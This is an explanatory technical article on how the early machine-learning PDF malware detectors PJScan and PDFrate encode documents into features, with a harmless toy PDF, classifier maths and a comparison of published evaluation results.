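# How early machine-learning detectors of malicious PDFs described documents: PJScan, PDFrate and Hidost

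## How a PDF file is built and how a learned detector reads it

The Portable Document Format (PDF) is designed to make documents look the same on any screen or printer. Adobe Systems created it in 1993, and it became an open standard, ISO 32000-1, in 2008. A malicious PDF exploits a flaw in the program that opens it, usually to run the attacker's code on the victim's computer. Between 2011 and 2013, academic researchers built detectors that learned from examples to tell malicious PDFs from ordinary ones. PJScan uses the JavaScript inside a document, PDFrate uses metadata and counts from the file's raw bytes, and the method later known as Hidost uses the tree of objects that makes up the document. Each detector first turns a document into a list of numbers, and the way it does this largely determines what an attacker would have to change to avoid detection.

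### Why attackers turned to PDFs

*Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files* (Šrndić, 2017) traces the problem of malicious PDFs to 2008, when the first critical vulnerability in Adobe Reader became known. By the end of 2010 there were more than 50. Symantec's *Global Internet Security Threat Report* attributed 49 percent of web-based attacks in 2009 to malicious PDF activity, up from 11 percent in 2008. That figure counts suspicious downloads that matched one of Symantec's network signatures, so it measures attempts, not infections. InternetNews' *PDF Malware on the Rise* (2011) reported a finding by MessageLabs, a unit of Symantec, that 65 percent of targeted attacks in 2010 used PDFs, over 12 percentage points more than in 2009.

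PDF attracted attackers because almost every computer had a PDF reader and browsers could open PDFs automatically. In SC Magazine's *Symantec finds readers, plug-ins new exploit haven* (2010), a Symantec manager said that vendors had become faster at patching browsers and operating systems, which left plug-ins and document readers as the next target. Users also thought of documents as safe, as *Threat Modelling Adobe PDF* (Brandis and Steller) points out, and companies rarely blocked them. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2018) calls PDF the most dangerous infection vector from 2010 to 2014, after which Office files took its place.

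Most of these attacks needed JavaScript, which the format supports for tasks such as form validation. The script triggers the flaw, often by calling a badly written function in Reader's JavaScript interface, and diverts the program to shellcode, a short piece of machine code that typically writes malware to disk and starts it. Šrndić sorts the Reader flaws into bugs in the JavaScript interface (the largest group), bugs elsewhere that still require JavaScript to exploit, and a small number, such as one in font handling, that don't involve JavaScript.

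Antivirus products of the time relied mainly on signatures, which are patterns from malware that analysts had already studied. *Combining Static and Dynamic Analysis for the Detection of Malicious Documents* (Tzermias, Sykiotakis and colleagues, 2011) tested 197 malicious PDFs on VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through many antivirus engines. About half of the samples got past at least half of the 41 engines, and 24 got past at least 80 percent. The researchers then disguised the script and its encoding in nine files they had generated with a public exploit toolkit, and ten engines or fewer recognised the disguised versions. VirusTotal runs only the file-scanning part of each product, so a full installation might have done better, but the result still shows that a little rewriting could defeat a signature.

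The alternative was dynamic analysis, which opens the file, or at least runs its script, in an instrumented environment and watches for an attack. MDScan, built by Tzermias and colleagues, runs the script in a JavaScript interpreter and searches each new string in memory for shellcode. It caught 176 of the 197 files. Of the 21 it missed, 15 did not use shellcode and relied on features such as the command to launch an embedded program. Dynamic analysis is also slow. In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, Šrndić and Laskov put the delay at seconds per document for ShellOS, which looks for shellcode in memory, and at hundreds of milliseconds for methods that execute only the JavaScript. An exploit may also work on only one combination of reader version and operating system, and a sandbox without that combination will record nothing unusual.

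This left room for static classifiers, which examine the file without running anything in it. They are orders of magnitude faster, so they can keep up with a mail gateway or a web proxy, but they miss anything that the document fetches or assembles only when it runs. The earliest static methods counted short byte sequences in the raw file, so PDF's ordinary compression was enough to hide the relevant bytes. How well a static method handles compression depends on how it treats the file's structure.

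### Objects, references and the toy file

The document below contains a script that only shows a greeting. It is a simplified version of an example that Šrndić and Laskov use, and it omits byte offsets and some entries that a complete file would need. Later sections show how each detector encodes this file.

```
%PDF-1.7
1 0 obj
<< /Type /Catalog
   /OpenAction << /S /JavaScript /JS (alert('Hello!')) >>
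   /Pages 2 0 R >>
endobj
2 0 obj
<< /Type /Pages /Count 2 /Kids [ 3 0 R 4 0 R ] >>
endobj
3 0 obj
<< /Type /Page /Parent 2 0 R >>
endobj
4 0 obj
<< /Type /Page /Parent 2 0 R >>
endobj
5 0 obj
<< /Author (Ann) /Producer (Demo) >>
endobj
xref
...
trailer
<< /Root 1 0 R /Info 5 0 R >>
startxref
...
%%EOF
```

The first line is the header, which gives the version of the format. The body follows, here with five numbered objects. The cross-reference table comes next, under the keyword xref, and lists each object's position in bytes from the start of the file. The trailer at the end identifies the objects a PDF reader should start from, and the number under startxref gives the position of the table. The reader therefore begins near the end of the file, finds the table and uses it to jump to the objects it needs.

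Objects come in nine types. Booleans, numbers, strings, names and the null object hold a single value. Strings are written in round brackets, like (Ann), and names begin with a slash, like /Catalog. An array is an ordered list in square brackets. A dictionary is an unordered set of pairs between double angle brackets. Each pair has a name as its key and any object as its value; object 5 is a dictionary with two pairs. A stream is a dictionary followed by a run of bytes, such as an image, and the dictionary records how to decompress or decode those bytes. An indirect object is any of these with a number attached, so that other objects can point to it. The notation 2 0 R is an indirect reference to object 2. The zero is a generation number, which tracks versions of an object and rarely has another value.

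Since version 1.5 of the format, a stream can also contain other objects. Object streams were meant to store many small objects compactly, and attackers adopted them because compression hides the contents from a plain text search. In an ordinary file, even the Catalog can be stored in one. Every object in the toy file could therefore be moved into a single compressed stream. The document would open as before, but a search of its bytes for /JS would find nothing.

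The Catalog, object 1, is the root of the document. Its /Pages entry points to object 2, which contains the page count, two, and lists the pages under /Kids. Each page points back to object 2 through /Parent. The Catalog's /OpenAction entry holds a small dictionary that instructs the PDF reader to run the script under /JS when the document opens. Object 5 is the information dictionary, with the author and the name of the producing software. It can be reached only through the trailer's /Info entry, not from the Catalog.

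### Physical file and logical document

The toy file can be described in two ways, and the detectors differ in which one they use. It is physically a sequence of bytes in a fixed order, and logically a graph whose nodes are objects and whose edges are the keys and references that connect them. The passage of Adobe's specification in VeryPDF's *Other General Properties* says that the order of objects in the file has no meaning and that programs should follow references from object to object. Moving object 5 to the front of the body would change the bytes and offsets but not the document. The graph is not strictly a tree, because object 2 leads to object 3, which leads back to object 2 through /Parent. A program that walks the graph therefore needs a rule for when to stop.

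A PDF file can contain material that isn't part of the current document. Software that edits a PDF may leave the old contents in place and append a new body, cross-reference table and trailer that describe only the changes. Replaced objects then stay in the file, and a program that counts keywords without checking the table will include the keywords in those objects.

PDF readers tolerate broken files. Maiorca and colleagues write that readers parse only the objects listed in the cross-reference table, which is true for well-formed files. But Tzermias and colleagues show a file that Adobe Reader opened normally even though it had no cross-reference table and lacked some other required keywords. Reader and a strict parser can therefore extract different contents from the same file, and a detector that relies on the parser will repeat its mistakes.

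Finding the JavaScript is harder in a real PDF than in the toy file. According to Šrndić, scripts belong to action dictionaries, whose /S entry can take 18 values, of which /JavaScript and /Rendition matter here. The code is stored under /JS, either as a string or as a reference to another object, usually a compressed stream. These dictionaries can be reached from the Catalog's /OpenAction or /AA entry (the latter for additional automatic actions), a document-wide list of named scripts, the outline, or individual pages, attachments and forms. A script can also fetch text from elsewhere in the document, such as the author field of the information dictionary, and execute it as code. Static extraction will find the initial script but may miss the code it assembles.

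None of these features alone shows that a PDF is malicious. Benign documents also use /JS, /OpenAction and embedded files, and even heavily obfuscated code can have a legitimate purpose, such as protecting proprietary software from copying. A rule that blocked every PDF with a script would also block ordinary forms, which is one reason researchers began using machine learning to combine many weak signs.

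### From document to verdict

A classifier works on a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents one document, rather than on the document itself. Suppose the features are the number of /JS keys, the number of pages and the length of the author's name. The toy file's vector is then (1, 2, 3). Any other file with one /JS key, two pages and a three-letter author name has the same vector, so the classifier must give it the same label, whatever its script does.

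The training set is a collection of such vectors, each normally labeled malicious or benign. The labels are less reliable than they may appear. Šrndić and Laskov counted a VirusTotal file as malicious if at least five antivirus engines flagged it and as benign if none did, and they discarded files flagged by one to four. This is a sensible way to get clean labels for hundreds of thousands of files, but it removes files on which the engines disagreed, presumably the hard ones, from both the training and test sets.

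A learning algorithm uses the training set to produce a model, which gives each new vector a score. The detector flags a file as malicious if its score reaches the decision threshold. The true positive rate is the fraction of malicious files that it flags, and the false positive rate is the fraction of benign files that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. The false positive rate needs to be very small because benign files are much more common than malicious ones. If a mail gateway handles 100,000 benign and 100 malicious PDFs a day, a detector with a true positive rate of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent will flag 95 malicious files and 100 benign ones, so more than half of its warnings will be wrong.

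Results also depend on which files researchers use for testing. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the data at random into five parts and test a model on each part after training it on the other four. This mixes old and new files, so the model may already have learned from files related to the attack it is supposed to discover. Testing on files that appeared after the training set is closer to real use and usually harder.

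A decision tree, one of the few learning algorithms these detectors use, is a sequence of tests on single features. It might first check whether a document has any /JS key and, if so, whether it has more than three pages, continuing until a final branch gives the verdict. At each branch, the training algorithm picks the feature and cut-off that best separate the malicious from the benign files that reach it. Security staff appreciate being able to read the resulting rules. Changing a feature can affect the verdict only if its value crosses a cut-off.

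*Malicious PDF Detection Using Metadata and Structural Features* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2012) describes PDFrate, a detector that uses a random forest. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the training files and limited to a random selection of features at each split. The trees therefore differ, and their errors partly cancel. The score is the share of trees that classify the file as malicious. A feature that dominates one tree may not appear near the top of another, so changing the score by a large amount normally requires changing several features.

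A linear support vector machine (SVM) assigns a weight to every feature and computes

f(x) = w · x − ρ,

where x is the feature vector, w the vector of weights and ρ a threshold. A positive result means malicious, a negative one benign. Geometrically, the equation f(x) = 0 describes a flat surface, and training places it so that the gap between the two classes is as wide as possible, with some allowance for files on the wrong side. Each feature contributes on its own: one more unit of it shifts the score by the same amount regardless of what else the document contains.

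The SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel can draw a curved boundary. It compares the new file with selected training files xᵢ, the support vectors, and computes

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − ρ, with k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²).

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious support vector and −1 for a benign one, αᵢ is a weight learned in training, and k measures similarity, from 1 for identical vectors towards 0 for distant ones. The constant γ sets how fast similarity falls as distance grows. Šrndić and Laskov chose γ = 0.0025 for features that are either 0 or 1, for which the squared distance is the number of features on which two files differ. Similarity is about 0.98 for files with ten differences and about 0.37 for files with 400. The effect of a single feature depends on all the others, because they determine which known files the document resembles.

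PJScan uses a one-class SVM, which learns from malicious examples alone. Šrndić explains that benign PDFs with JavaScript were rare and that confirming they were benign took a lot of manual work. In the version he describes, training finds a sphere with centre c and radius R that encloses all but a share of at most ν of the malicious vectors, where the designer sets ν beforehand. A kernel can again replace the sphere with a more flexible shape. A new file is classified as malicious if it lies within distance R of the centre, and as benign otherwise. This reverses the usual approach to anomaly detection, which flags unusual files. Here a file passes if it is sufficiently unlike the attacks in the training set, whether or not it resembles any normal document.

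### Incidental and controllable features

All of these algorithms look for differences between two sets of files, without information about why those differences exist. If the malicious files in the training data tended to lack an author's name, a missing name becomes evidence that a file is malicious. Such a feature is incidental, meaning that it accompanies malicious files in the training data but the attack does not need it. A feature is attacker-controllable if whoever creates the file can change its value while the attack still works.

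Whether a feature is incidental and whether it is controllable are independent. The author's name is both, since anyone who writes a file can type a name into it. Other incidental features can be hard to set to a chosen value, such as a ratio that shifts with every other edit to the file. An attack that runs from a script under /JS needs at least one such key, so for that attack the presence of a /JS key is neither incidental nor controllable. The number of /JS keys is still controllable, at least upwards, because the file's author can add harmless scripts.

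## JavaScript as a sequence of lexical tokens: PJScan

PJScan examines only the code stored under a document's /JS keys. Laskov and Šrndić, who built it, describe its three stages in *Static Detection of Malicious JavaScript-Bearing PDF Documents* (2011): a parser extracts the scripts, a scanner reduces them to token codes, and a one-class SVM compares the result with a model of known attacks. Analysts can also use the extractor alone to save a document's scripts as text files, according to Srndic's project page for the tool, *PJScan*.

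### Extracting the scripts

The extractor uses Poppler, an open-source library for displaying PDFs. Laskov and Šrndić chose it over writing their own parser because the extractor had to handle object streams, several text encodings and files that depart from the standard. The extractor starts at the Catalog and checks each place where the standard allows a JavaScript or Rendition action. When it finds a /JS entry there, it follows any reference, then decompresses and decodes the text. PJScan would therefore still find the script if the toy file's objects were moved into a compressed stream.

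To save time, the extractor fully processes only the objects that can contain such actions. If it finds no script, PJScan lets the file pass without further analysis.

PJScan therefore misses some scripts. After publication, Šrndić learned of the XML Forms Architecture (XFA), an Adobe specification for interactive forms. The PDF standard refers to XFA but does not include it, and XFA forms can contain JavaScript that PJScan doesn't look for. PJScan also doesn't open PDF files attached to other PDF files or recover code that a script fetches from elsewhere in the document.

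### Turning a script into tokens

Before a JavaScript interpreter runs a program, it splits the text into tokens, the smallest units of code, such as a name, a bracket or a string. PJScan uses a version of SpiderMonkey, Mozilla's interpreter, modified to stop after this step, so none of the code runs. Each token has a number from −1 to 85, where −1 signals an error.

Debian's *jsscan.h*, a copy of SpiderMonkey's token list from the period, has the same range and codes as the examples in the PJScan paper. Every identifier has the code 29, every number 30 and every string 31. All assignment operators, such as = and +=, share the code 4, and the comparison operators <, <=, > and >= share 13. Keywords such as var and if have their own codes.

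The toy file's script, alert('Hello!'), becomes

29, 27, 31, 28, 0

for the identifier, the opening bracket, the string, the closing bracket and the end of the file. A semicolon after the closing bracket would add a 2 before the 0.

Laskov and Šrndić also tried nine extra tokens that they considered signs of malicious code. Five indicate the length of a string: 101 for fewer than 10 characters, 102 for fewer than 100, 103 for fewer than 1,000, 104 for fewer than 10,000 and 105 for anything longer. The other four mark calls to particular functions. Tokens 120 and 122 stand for unescape and fromCharCode, both of which can turn encoded data back into text. Token 123 stands for eval, which runs text as code, and 121 for setTimeOut, which in a PDF can do the same after a delay.

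The paper does not specify whether a length token replaces the ordinary string token or is added to it. Replacement seems more natural because a scanner produces one token per string. With replacement, the toy script would become 29, 27, 101, 28, 0. The paper's worked example uses plain 31s.

This encoding discards much of the program. Šrndić calls the loss of names identifier erasure. The toy script would have the same tokens if it called print instead of alert, or if its function's name were twenty random letters. Without the extra tokens, the encoding also discards the contents and length of strings. The 35,990 distinct scripts in the 2011 data produced only 6,419 distinct token sequences.

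The loss of detail was partly intentional, because attackers routinely disguised their scripts, and changing names or rewriting strings leaves the tokens unchanged. The loss also seems to have done little harm to the labels. When Laskov and Šrndić reviewed the scripts in files that no antivirus engine had flagged, they never had to give different labels to files with the same tokens.

The kind and order of the tokens remain, and they reflect how the program is put together. If a script joins pieces of text and passes them to a function, its token sequence still contains a run of strings and plus signs inside brackets. The paper's worked example is a real attack of this sort. It assembles the word eval from two strings, so its sequence would show the joining but would not include the special token for eval.

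### From tokens to a vector

An SVM needs vectors of a fixed length, but scripts vary in length. PJScan therefore represents each script by its 4-grams, which are runs of four consecutive tokens. It slides a window along the sequence one token at a time and records each 4-gram. Every possible 4-gram has its own position in the vector.

The position comes from writing the four codes next to each other as 8-bit numbers and reading the result as one 32-bit number. In Šrndić's illustration of the method, the end-of-file token is not part of any 4-gram. The toy script then has just one, (29, 27, 31, 28), or NAME ( STR ) in readable form, and its position is

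29 · 2²⁴ + 27 · 2¹⁶ + 31 · 2⁸ + 28 = 488,316,700.

The vector has 2³² positions, about 4.3 billion, but almost all of them are zero. One of the trained models used only 4,055.

If a document has several scripts, PJScan adds their vectors together. It then replaces every count above zero with 1 and scales the vector to length 1, so a document with n different 4-grams has the value 1/√n at each of their positions. A document with 300 copies of the toy script therefore has the same vector as a document with one.

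### Learning from attacks alone

Laskov and Šrndić had plenty of malicious examples, because VirusTotal receives many malicious PDFs and its antivirus engines label them. They downloaded 65,942 PDFs in three batches between November 2010 and February 2011. The extractor found JavaScript in 59 percent of the 25,691 files flagged by at least one of VirusTotal's 42 engines, but in only 2.4 percent of the unflagged files, which left 960 possible benign examples.

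Even those 960 files had to be checked by hand, because PDFs had no equivalent of Google Safe Browsing, which researchers could use to check whether a web address was known to be harmful. This check found that 52 were malicious. The rest varied little. Unflagged files with JavaScript contained 241 scripts on average, but most of these were single lines that set the zoom level and page number. The 960 files had only 447 distinct sets of token sequences, counting each batch separately. Laskov and Šrndić judged this too little to train on and used the files for testing instead.

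PJScan flags a document with vector x if ‖x − c‖ ≤ R, where c and R are the centre and radius of the sphere learned from the malicious files. Because every document vector has length 1, the squared distance can be rewritten as

‖x − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2 c · x.

Only the last term depends on the document. To calculate c · x, one adds up the centre's weights for all the 4-grams that the document contains and divides the sum by √n. Laskov and Šrndić call this quantity the "weighted overlap": the larger it is, the closer the document is to the centre. (This assumes a linear kernel, which the paper's ranking of individual 4-grams by weight implies.)

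### Results in 2011

To test PJScan on known attacks, Laskov and Šrndić used the 15,279 flagged files with JavaScript. They split the files into two parts with about the same number of distinct token sequences, trained on one part and tested on the other, then swapped the two. PJScan detected 84.8 percent of the files.

This figure depends largely on the setting ν, which the designers fixed at 0.15 after some trial runs. That value allows training to leave up to 15 percent of the malicious examples outside the sphere, so one would expect a detection rate of roughly 85 percent when the test files resemble the training files.

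The rate also excludes files without an extractable script. If they are included, PJScan caught only about half of the PDFs that the antivirus engines had flagged. The share of flagged files with a script also varied sharply between batches: it was 87 percent in November, 17 percent in January and 65 percent in February. A mail gateway that relied on PJScan alone would therefore have missed most of the flagged files in January.

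The test on unknown attacks used the 52 malicious files that every antivirus engine had missed. PJScan detected 37 of them, or 71 percent. These attacks were new to the antivirus products but came from the same months as the training data, so the test doesn't show how well the model would detect later attacks. Eleven of the 15 files PJScan missed contained essentially the same line, a call to setTimeOut that runs code stored in the document's information dictionary. Without those 11 files, the detection rate would have been 90 percent.

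PJScan wrongly flagged 148 of roughly 40,000 benign files, a false positive rate of about 0.37 percent. But nearly all benign files passed because they contained no JavaScript. Among those that did contain it, PJScan wrongly flagged 16 percent. An office that exchanges many interactive forms would therefore see a false positive rate far above 0.37 percent.

For comparison, Laskov and Šrndić submitted the same files to Wepawet, an online service that also executed the scripts. Wepawet found 90 percent of the unknown attacks and raised no false alarms, but it detected only 64 percent of the known ones. Laskov and Šrndić suspected that Wepawet had trouble extracting the code.

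PJScan was much faster, taking 23 milliseconds per file on a desktop computer running eight processes. Extraction accounted for 88 percent of that time.

The extra tokens made almost no difference. With them, detection of known attacks rose from 84.8 to 85.2 percent, detection of unknown attacks stayed the same, and false positives among benign files with scripts rose from 16.4 to 17.4 percent. If PJScan had worked mainly by recognising functions used for obfuscation, explicit tokens for eval and unescape should have helped more.

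### Attack, obfuscation or ordinary code?

The centre of the sphere shows what the model had learned, because each 4-gram has a weight there. These were the five heaviest in one of the trained models:

| Rank | 4-gram | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NAME . NAME ( | calling a method of an object |
| 2 | NAME ASSIGN STR ; | storing text in a variable |
| 3 | NAME ( NAME ) | calling a function |
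| 4 | ( NAME ) ; | ending a function call |
| 5 | ; VAR NAME ASSIGN | declaring a variable |

None of these five patterns is specific to attacks or to obfuscation, since almost any program of moderate length contains them. The encoding discards the most specific evidence of an attack. It replaces the name of the vulnerable function with 29, as it does any other name, and shellcode written as text with 31. The benign script that the model rejected most strongly was print(true). Laskov and Šrndić concluded that PJScan worked because the scripts in benign PDFs were so rudimentary.

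The published weights also suggest that the toy file would probably fall outside the sphere and pass as benign. Its only 4-gram, NAME ( STR ), ranks seventh in the model with a weight of about 0.037, so the file's overlap with the centre is also about 0.037. The paper's example of a missed attack has a similar overlap: its five largest terms add up to 0.030, and the few others are small. A longer program can match more of the model's 4-grams. In the example of a detected attack, the five largest terms add up to only 0.021, but the weights imply that about 130 different 4-grams contribute to the total.

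Most of what PJScan measures is therefore incidental to an attack. An attack that uses JavaScript needs some code, but that code doesn't have to look more like a normal program than the scripts in benign documents do. The 4-grams in the example of a missed attack match the setTimeOut line from the eleven similar files. In those files, the malicious code was still in the document, but PJScan could see only a single function call. Attackers can also control most token patterns, since they decide how to write and divide the code.

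Obfuscation probably still contributed. Code that decodes and reassembles a hidden script adds assignments and function calls, which are the patterns with high weights. But if the model had learned only attackers' habits from 2010, it should have failed on later attacks. Šrndić cites a study by Jerome and colleagues that tested PJScan on files about two years newer than its training data. PJScan reached 82 percent accuracy on the files it could process, but those were only 3.9 percent of the collection and may well have been the ones most like the older attacks.

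Laskov and Šrndić themselves proposed going beyond tokens to the syntax of the code, and using compiler optimisation to strip out obfuscation.

### Retests: missing scripts and misjudged scripts

A detector of this kind can miss an attack because the extractor fails to extract the script or because the model misclassifies the script it receives. Later tests make it possible to roughly distinguish these two causes.

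Smutz and Stavrou tested PJScan in 2012 as a competitor to their own PDFrate. They trained it on 5,000 malicious files from a public collection. It extracted a script from 85 percent of those same files and detected 78 percent. They also tried it on 297 malicious files from a university network, most of them collected months after the public set. PJScan could classify only 17 percent of these and, they reported, detected 3 percent overall.

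The last figure doesn't agree with the others. The paper gives an error rate of 36 percent for the files that PJScan could classify, which would mean an overall detection rate of about 11 percent. Either way, the extractor failed on 83 percent of the attacks, so the model received no tokens from them. Smutz and Stavrou examined the unclassified files by hand and found that many did contain JavaScript, but in metadata or in damaged parts of the document where PJScan couldn't read it.

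A year later, Šrndić and Laskov compared PJScan with their new structural detector and removed this disadvantage by using only files from which PJScan could extract a script (30,157 malicious and 906 benign). PJScan detected 71.9 percent of the attacks, while the SVM version of the new detector found all but eight. Šrndić and Laskov attributed PJScan's misses to intricate obfuscation.

PJScan also raised only one false alarm on the 906 benign files, compared with a rate of 16 percent in 2011. Part of this improvement may be because the benign files now came from Google searches instead of VirusTotal, where people tend to upload files they already find suspicious. The drop in detection from 85 to 72 percent doesn't by itself show that the model had become worse, since it also raised far fewer false alarms.

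In *Extract Me If You Can*, Carmony, Zhang and colleagues (2016) later retrained PJScan and tested it on 1,453 malicious files that VirusTotal had received in February 2015. At least one of several tools had found JavaScript in each file. PJScan's own extractor found a script in 1,021 of them. The detector flagged 68 percent of the full set, equivalent to about 97 percent of the files with an extracted script.

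The table compares the tests. Some of the percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Test | Malicious files | Script extracted | Detected, if extracted | Detected overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laskov and Šrndić, known attacks | 25,691 | 59% | 85% | about 50% |
| Smutz and Stavrou, training files | 5,000 | 85% | 91% | 78% |
| Smutz and Stavrou, newer files | 297 | 17% | 64% | 3% as printed, 11% as calculated |
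| Šrndić and Laskov, 2012 files | 38,207 | 79% | 72% | 57% |
| Carmony and colleagues, 2015 files | 1,453 | 70% | 97% | 68% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Carmony and colleagues left out malicious files in which no tool had found a script, which makes the extractor look better than it would on a full collection. Even so, extraction success varied more than the model's performance, and extraction failures caused the worst result.

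The table also separates the two kinds of failure too cleanly, because a file counts as extracted if PJScan finds any script in it, even a single line that fetches the real code from somewhere else. The eleven setTimeOut files of 2011 would count as failures of the model, although PJScan never analyzed the code that carried out the attack. The same may be true of some of the 28 percent that it missed in 2013.

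Carmony and colleagues tested the importance of extraction more directly by replacing PJScan's extractor with a modified copy of Adobe Reader that recorded scripts as it ran them. They kept the token scheme and learning algorithm the same. Detection rose from 68 percent to 96 percent with Reader 9.5 and to 94 percent with Reader 11. Better extraction was the main reason, but the comparison also favoured the new extractor by leaving out files that the given version of Reader couldn't open, which removed attacks on other versions from both the training and the test data. The false positive rate rose slightly, from 0.18 percent to 0.32 percent with Reader 9.5 and to 0.20 percent with Reader 11.

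The improvement eliminated PJScan's main advantage, its speed. The original extractor took an average of 0.05 seconds per file, while the replacement took 3.9 seconds because it had to open each document in a virtual machine, let its scripts run and then restore the machine to a clean state.

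## Metadata and counts taken from the raw bytes: PDFrate and keyword counters

PDFrate avoids the extraction failures that limited PJScan because it doesn't need to find or read a script. Smutz and Stavrou wrote a program that runs regular expressions over the file's bytes. A regular expression is a search pattern that can describe a fixed string, such as /JS, or something more general, such as /Author followed by text in brackets. The program turns the matches into 202 numbers, and a random forest classifies the document from those numbers alone.

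Work on PDFrate began in 2009, when attackers were exploiting one newly discovered PDF flaw after another against chosen victims, according to *Announcing PDFrate Public Service* (2012), the blog post that opened the detector to the public as a website. PDFrate was originally meant to detect these targeted attacks, but it also worked on the malicious files that criminals distribute widely. The approach resembles spam filtering, which can use properties of a message that are harmless in themselves. Smutz and Stavrou expected malicious PDFs to resemble one another, and to differ from benign ones, whatever flaw they exploited.

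### From matches to numbers

The simplest features count matches. The toy file contains /JS once, /JavaScript once and no /Font marker, so count_js and count_javascript are 1 and count_font is 0. For other features, the program extracts a piece of text and measures it. The author's name is Ann, so author_len is 3, and the producing software is named Demo, so producer_len is 4. The program also uses the distance between matches. For example, it measures an object from the word obj to the next endobj. The shortest object in the toy file is 36 bytes long by this measure, so len_obj_min is 36. In this order, the six features represent the toy file as (1, 1, 0, 3, 4, 36).

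Replaced objects that remain in the file distort these counts. If someone corrects the author's name from Ann to Anna and the editing software appends a new information dictionary, the number of objects, count_obj, rises from 5 to 6. The file now also contains two author names. PDFrate doesn't determine which one is valid, but a separate feature, author_mismatch, records that they differ.

Smutz and Stavrou accepted such inaccuracies because the same file always produces the same numbers. A classifier needs consistent measurements more than correct ones. If the pattern for /Page also matched /Pages, the toy file would appear to have four pages instead of two, but the program would miscount every file in the training set in the same way.

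### What the features measure

Smutz and Stavrou describe 135 of the features in a technical report on a smaller version of PDFrate. Sorted by what they measure, these form eleven groups:

| Group | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword counts | 22 | count_js, count_font, count_objstm |
| Character counts in metadata fields | 36 | author_len, title_uc, producer_len |
| Character counts in document identifiers | 12 | pdfid0_len, pdfid1_num |
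| Dates | 8 | createdate_ts, moddate_tz, delta_ts |
| Object and stream lengths | 6 | len_obj_min, len_stream_max |
| Relative positions | 15 | pos_box_max, pos_eof_avg, pos_page_min |
| Page boxes | 7 | count_box_a4, count_box_letter |
| Images | 7 | image_totalpx, count_image_small |
| Ratios | 6 | ratio_size_page, ratio_imagepx_size |
| Mismatches | 14 | author_mismatch, pdfid_mismatch, count_stream_diff |
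| Whole file | 2 | size, version |

The largest group covers six text fields: title, author, subject, keywords, creator (the program used to write the document) and producer (the program that made the PDF). For each field, PDFrate records the length and the number of lower-case letters, upper-case letters, digits, dots and other characters. The toy file's author field has a length of 3, with one upper-case and two lower-case letters.

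Seven of the keyword features count disguised names. The PDF format lets software write any character of a name as a code, so a PDF reader treats /Open#41ction and /OpenAction as the same name. Features such as count_action_obs count these coded spellings, which ordinary software has little reason to produce.

The document identifiers are two strings in the trailer. Editing software should leave the first unchanged and replace the second with each revision. PDFrate checks whether the two are different (pdfid_mismatch) and whether the file contains conflicting versions of the first (pdfid0_mismatch). The date features record the document's creation and last modification dates, the time zone of each and the interval between them. The time zone may reflect where the attacker, or whoever made a reused template, was working, although the exploit doesn't depend on it.

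Page boxes are the rectangles that set the size of a page, and PDFrate counts how many match A4, US letter or legal paper. Its image features include the total number of pixels and the number of images in each of five size classes. One mismatch feature, count_stream_diff, is the difference between the number of stream and endstream markers, which should be zero in a well-formed file.

Relative positions are fractions of the file's length. A marker 900 bytes into a 1,000-byte file has the position 0.9, and appending another 1,000 bytes to the file lowers it to 0.45. Many features therefore change together. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov give the example that changing the number of lower-case letters in the author's name also changes the length of the name and the size of the file, which in turn changes the relative positions of any form markers.

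The other 67 features have no published description, though the conference paper names at least three of them: count_filter_obs, ref_min_id and pos_ref_avg. These are probably the number of disguised names of compression methods, the lowest object number in any reference and the average position of references.

### Why PDFrate doesn't parse the file

Smutz and Stavrou wrote their own extraction program because existing tools couldn't handle malformed documents. A parser has to interpret the whole file, or at least the structures that lead to the objects it needs, whereas a regular expression will match /JS even if the cross-reference table is missing or the surrounding object is damaged.

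Two malicious files that Smutz and Stavrou analyzed show how useful this can be. Both exploited the same flaw, in Reader's media.newPlayer function. One was a 4-megabyte email attachment aimed at a specific victim. It contained fonts and a news text about financial reform that the victim would never see, apparently left over from the benign document the attacker had built it from. Its two identifiers were the same, which suggested that the attacker hadn't used a normal PDF editor. Some of its streams were labeled as compressed but contained machine code and encrypted programs, so a parser that tried to decompress them would have failed.

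The other file came from a website and was only 2 kilobytes long. It had no end-of-file marker and no valid optional metadata. About 70 percent of it was an object that was labeled as the creator field but held a compressed script.

PDFrate could measure both files. 84.4 percent of its trees voted malicious for the large file, and all of them did for the small one. The lower score is plausible because the leftovers made the large file look more like an ordinary document, though not nearly enough for it to pass as one.

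Speed was another reason to avoid parsing, but the prototype lost some of this advantage because it read the whole file again for each pattern. Extracting the features of 10,000 documents took 14 minutes on a single processor core, or about 84 milliseconds per file, and classifying them all took about one second. Smutz and Stavrou estimated that matching all patterns in one pass would make extraction about ten times faster, roughly as fast as an antivirus scanner.

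The designers also wanted PDFrate to detect new attacks, so they avoided features that depend on specific strings. A document author's name could identify a particular attacker, so PDFrate uses the number of characters in the name instead. They also removed all features related to JBIG2, an image compression method, because these would have been strongly tied to one vulnerability. Such features could give excellent results on known attacks but poor results on new ones.

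This precaution works better for exploits than for tools. If an exploit toolkit always writes the same producer name, every file it creates has the same producer_len, producer_uc and producer_lc. That combination can still point to the toolkit, even without the name.

PDFrate can still count keywords and dictionary keys in an encrypted PDF, because PDF software encrypts individual strings and streams and leaves the keywords and keys readable. Smutz and Stavrou write that metadata extraction also works as usual. That can't be entirely right for the character counts, because encryption changes the characters in an author's name or title, even where it preserves the length.

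In the technical report, Smutz and Stavrou explain that they chose features by looking at documents of each class, then examining the files that the classifier got wrong and adding features that would separate them. They repeated this until the error rate was very low. If they used the training collection for this, as seems likely, accuracy on the same collection will be somewhat inflated, and a separate set of files is a better test.

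### What compressed object streams hide

PDFrate doesn't decompress anything. This matters little for streams that contain images or page text, because most of the relevant features use only the number and length of the streams. Object streams are a bigger problem, since they can hold the dictionaries whose keywords and text fields PDFrate is meant to measure.

If the toy file's five objects were packed into one compressed object stream, count_js would fall from 1 to 0, and author_len would no longer reflect the name Ann. The file would also lose its trailer keyword, because files of this type store the trailer's entries in another stream. The vector would still describe the file's packaging, including the presence of an object stream, the lengths of the streams and the positions of the remaining markers.

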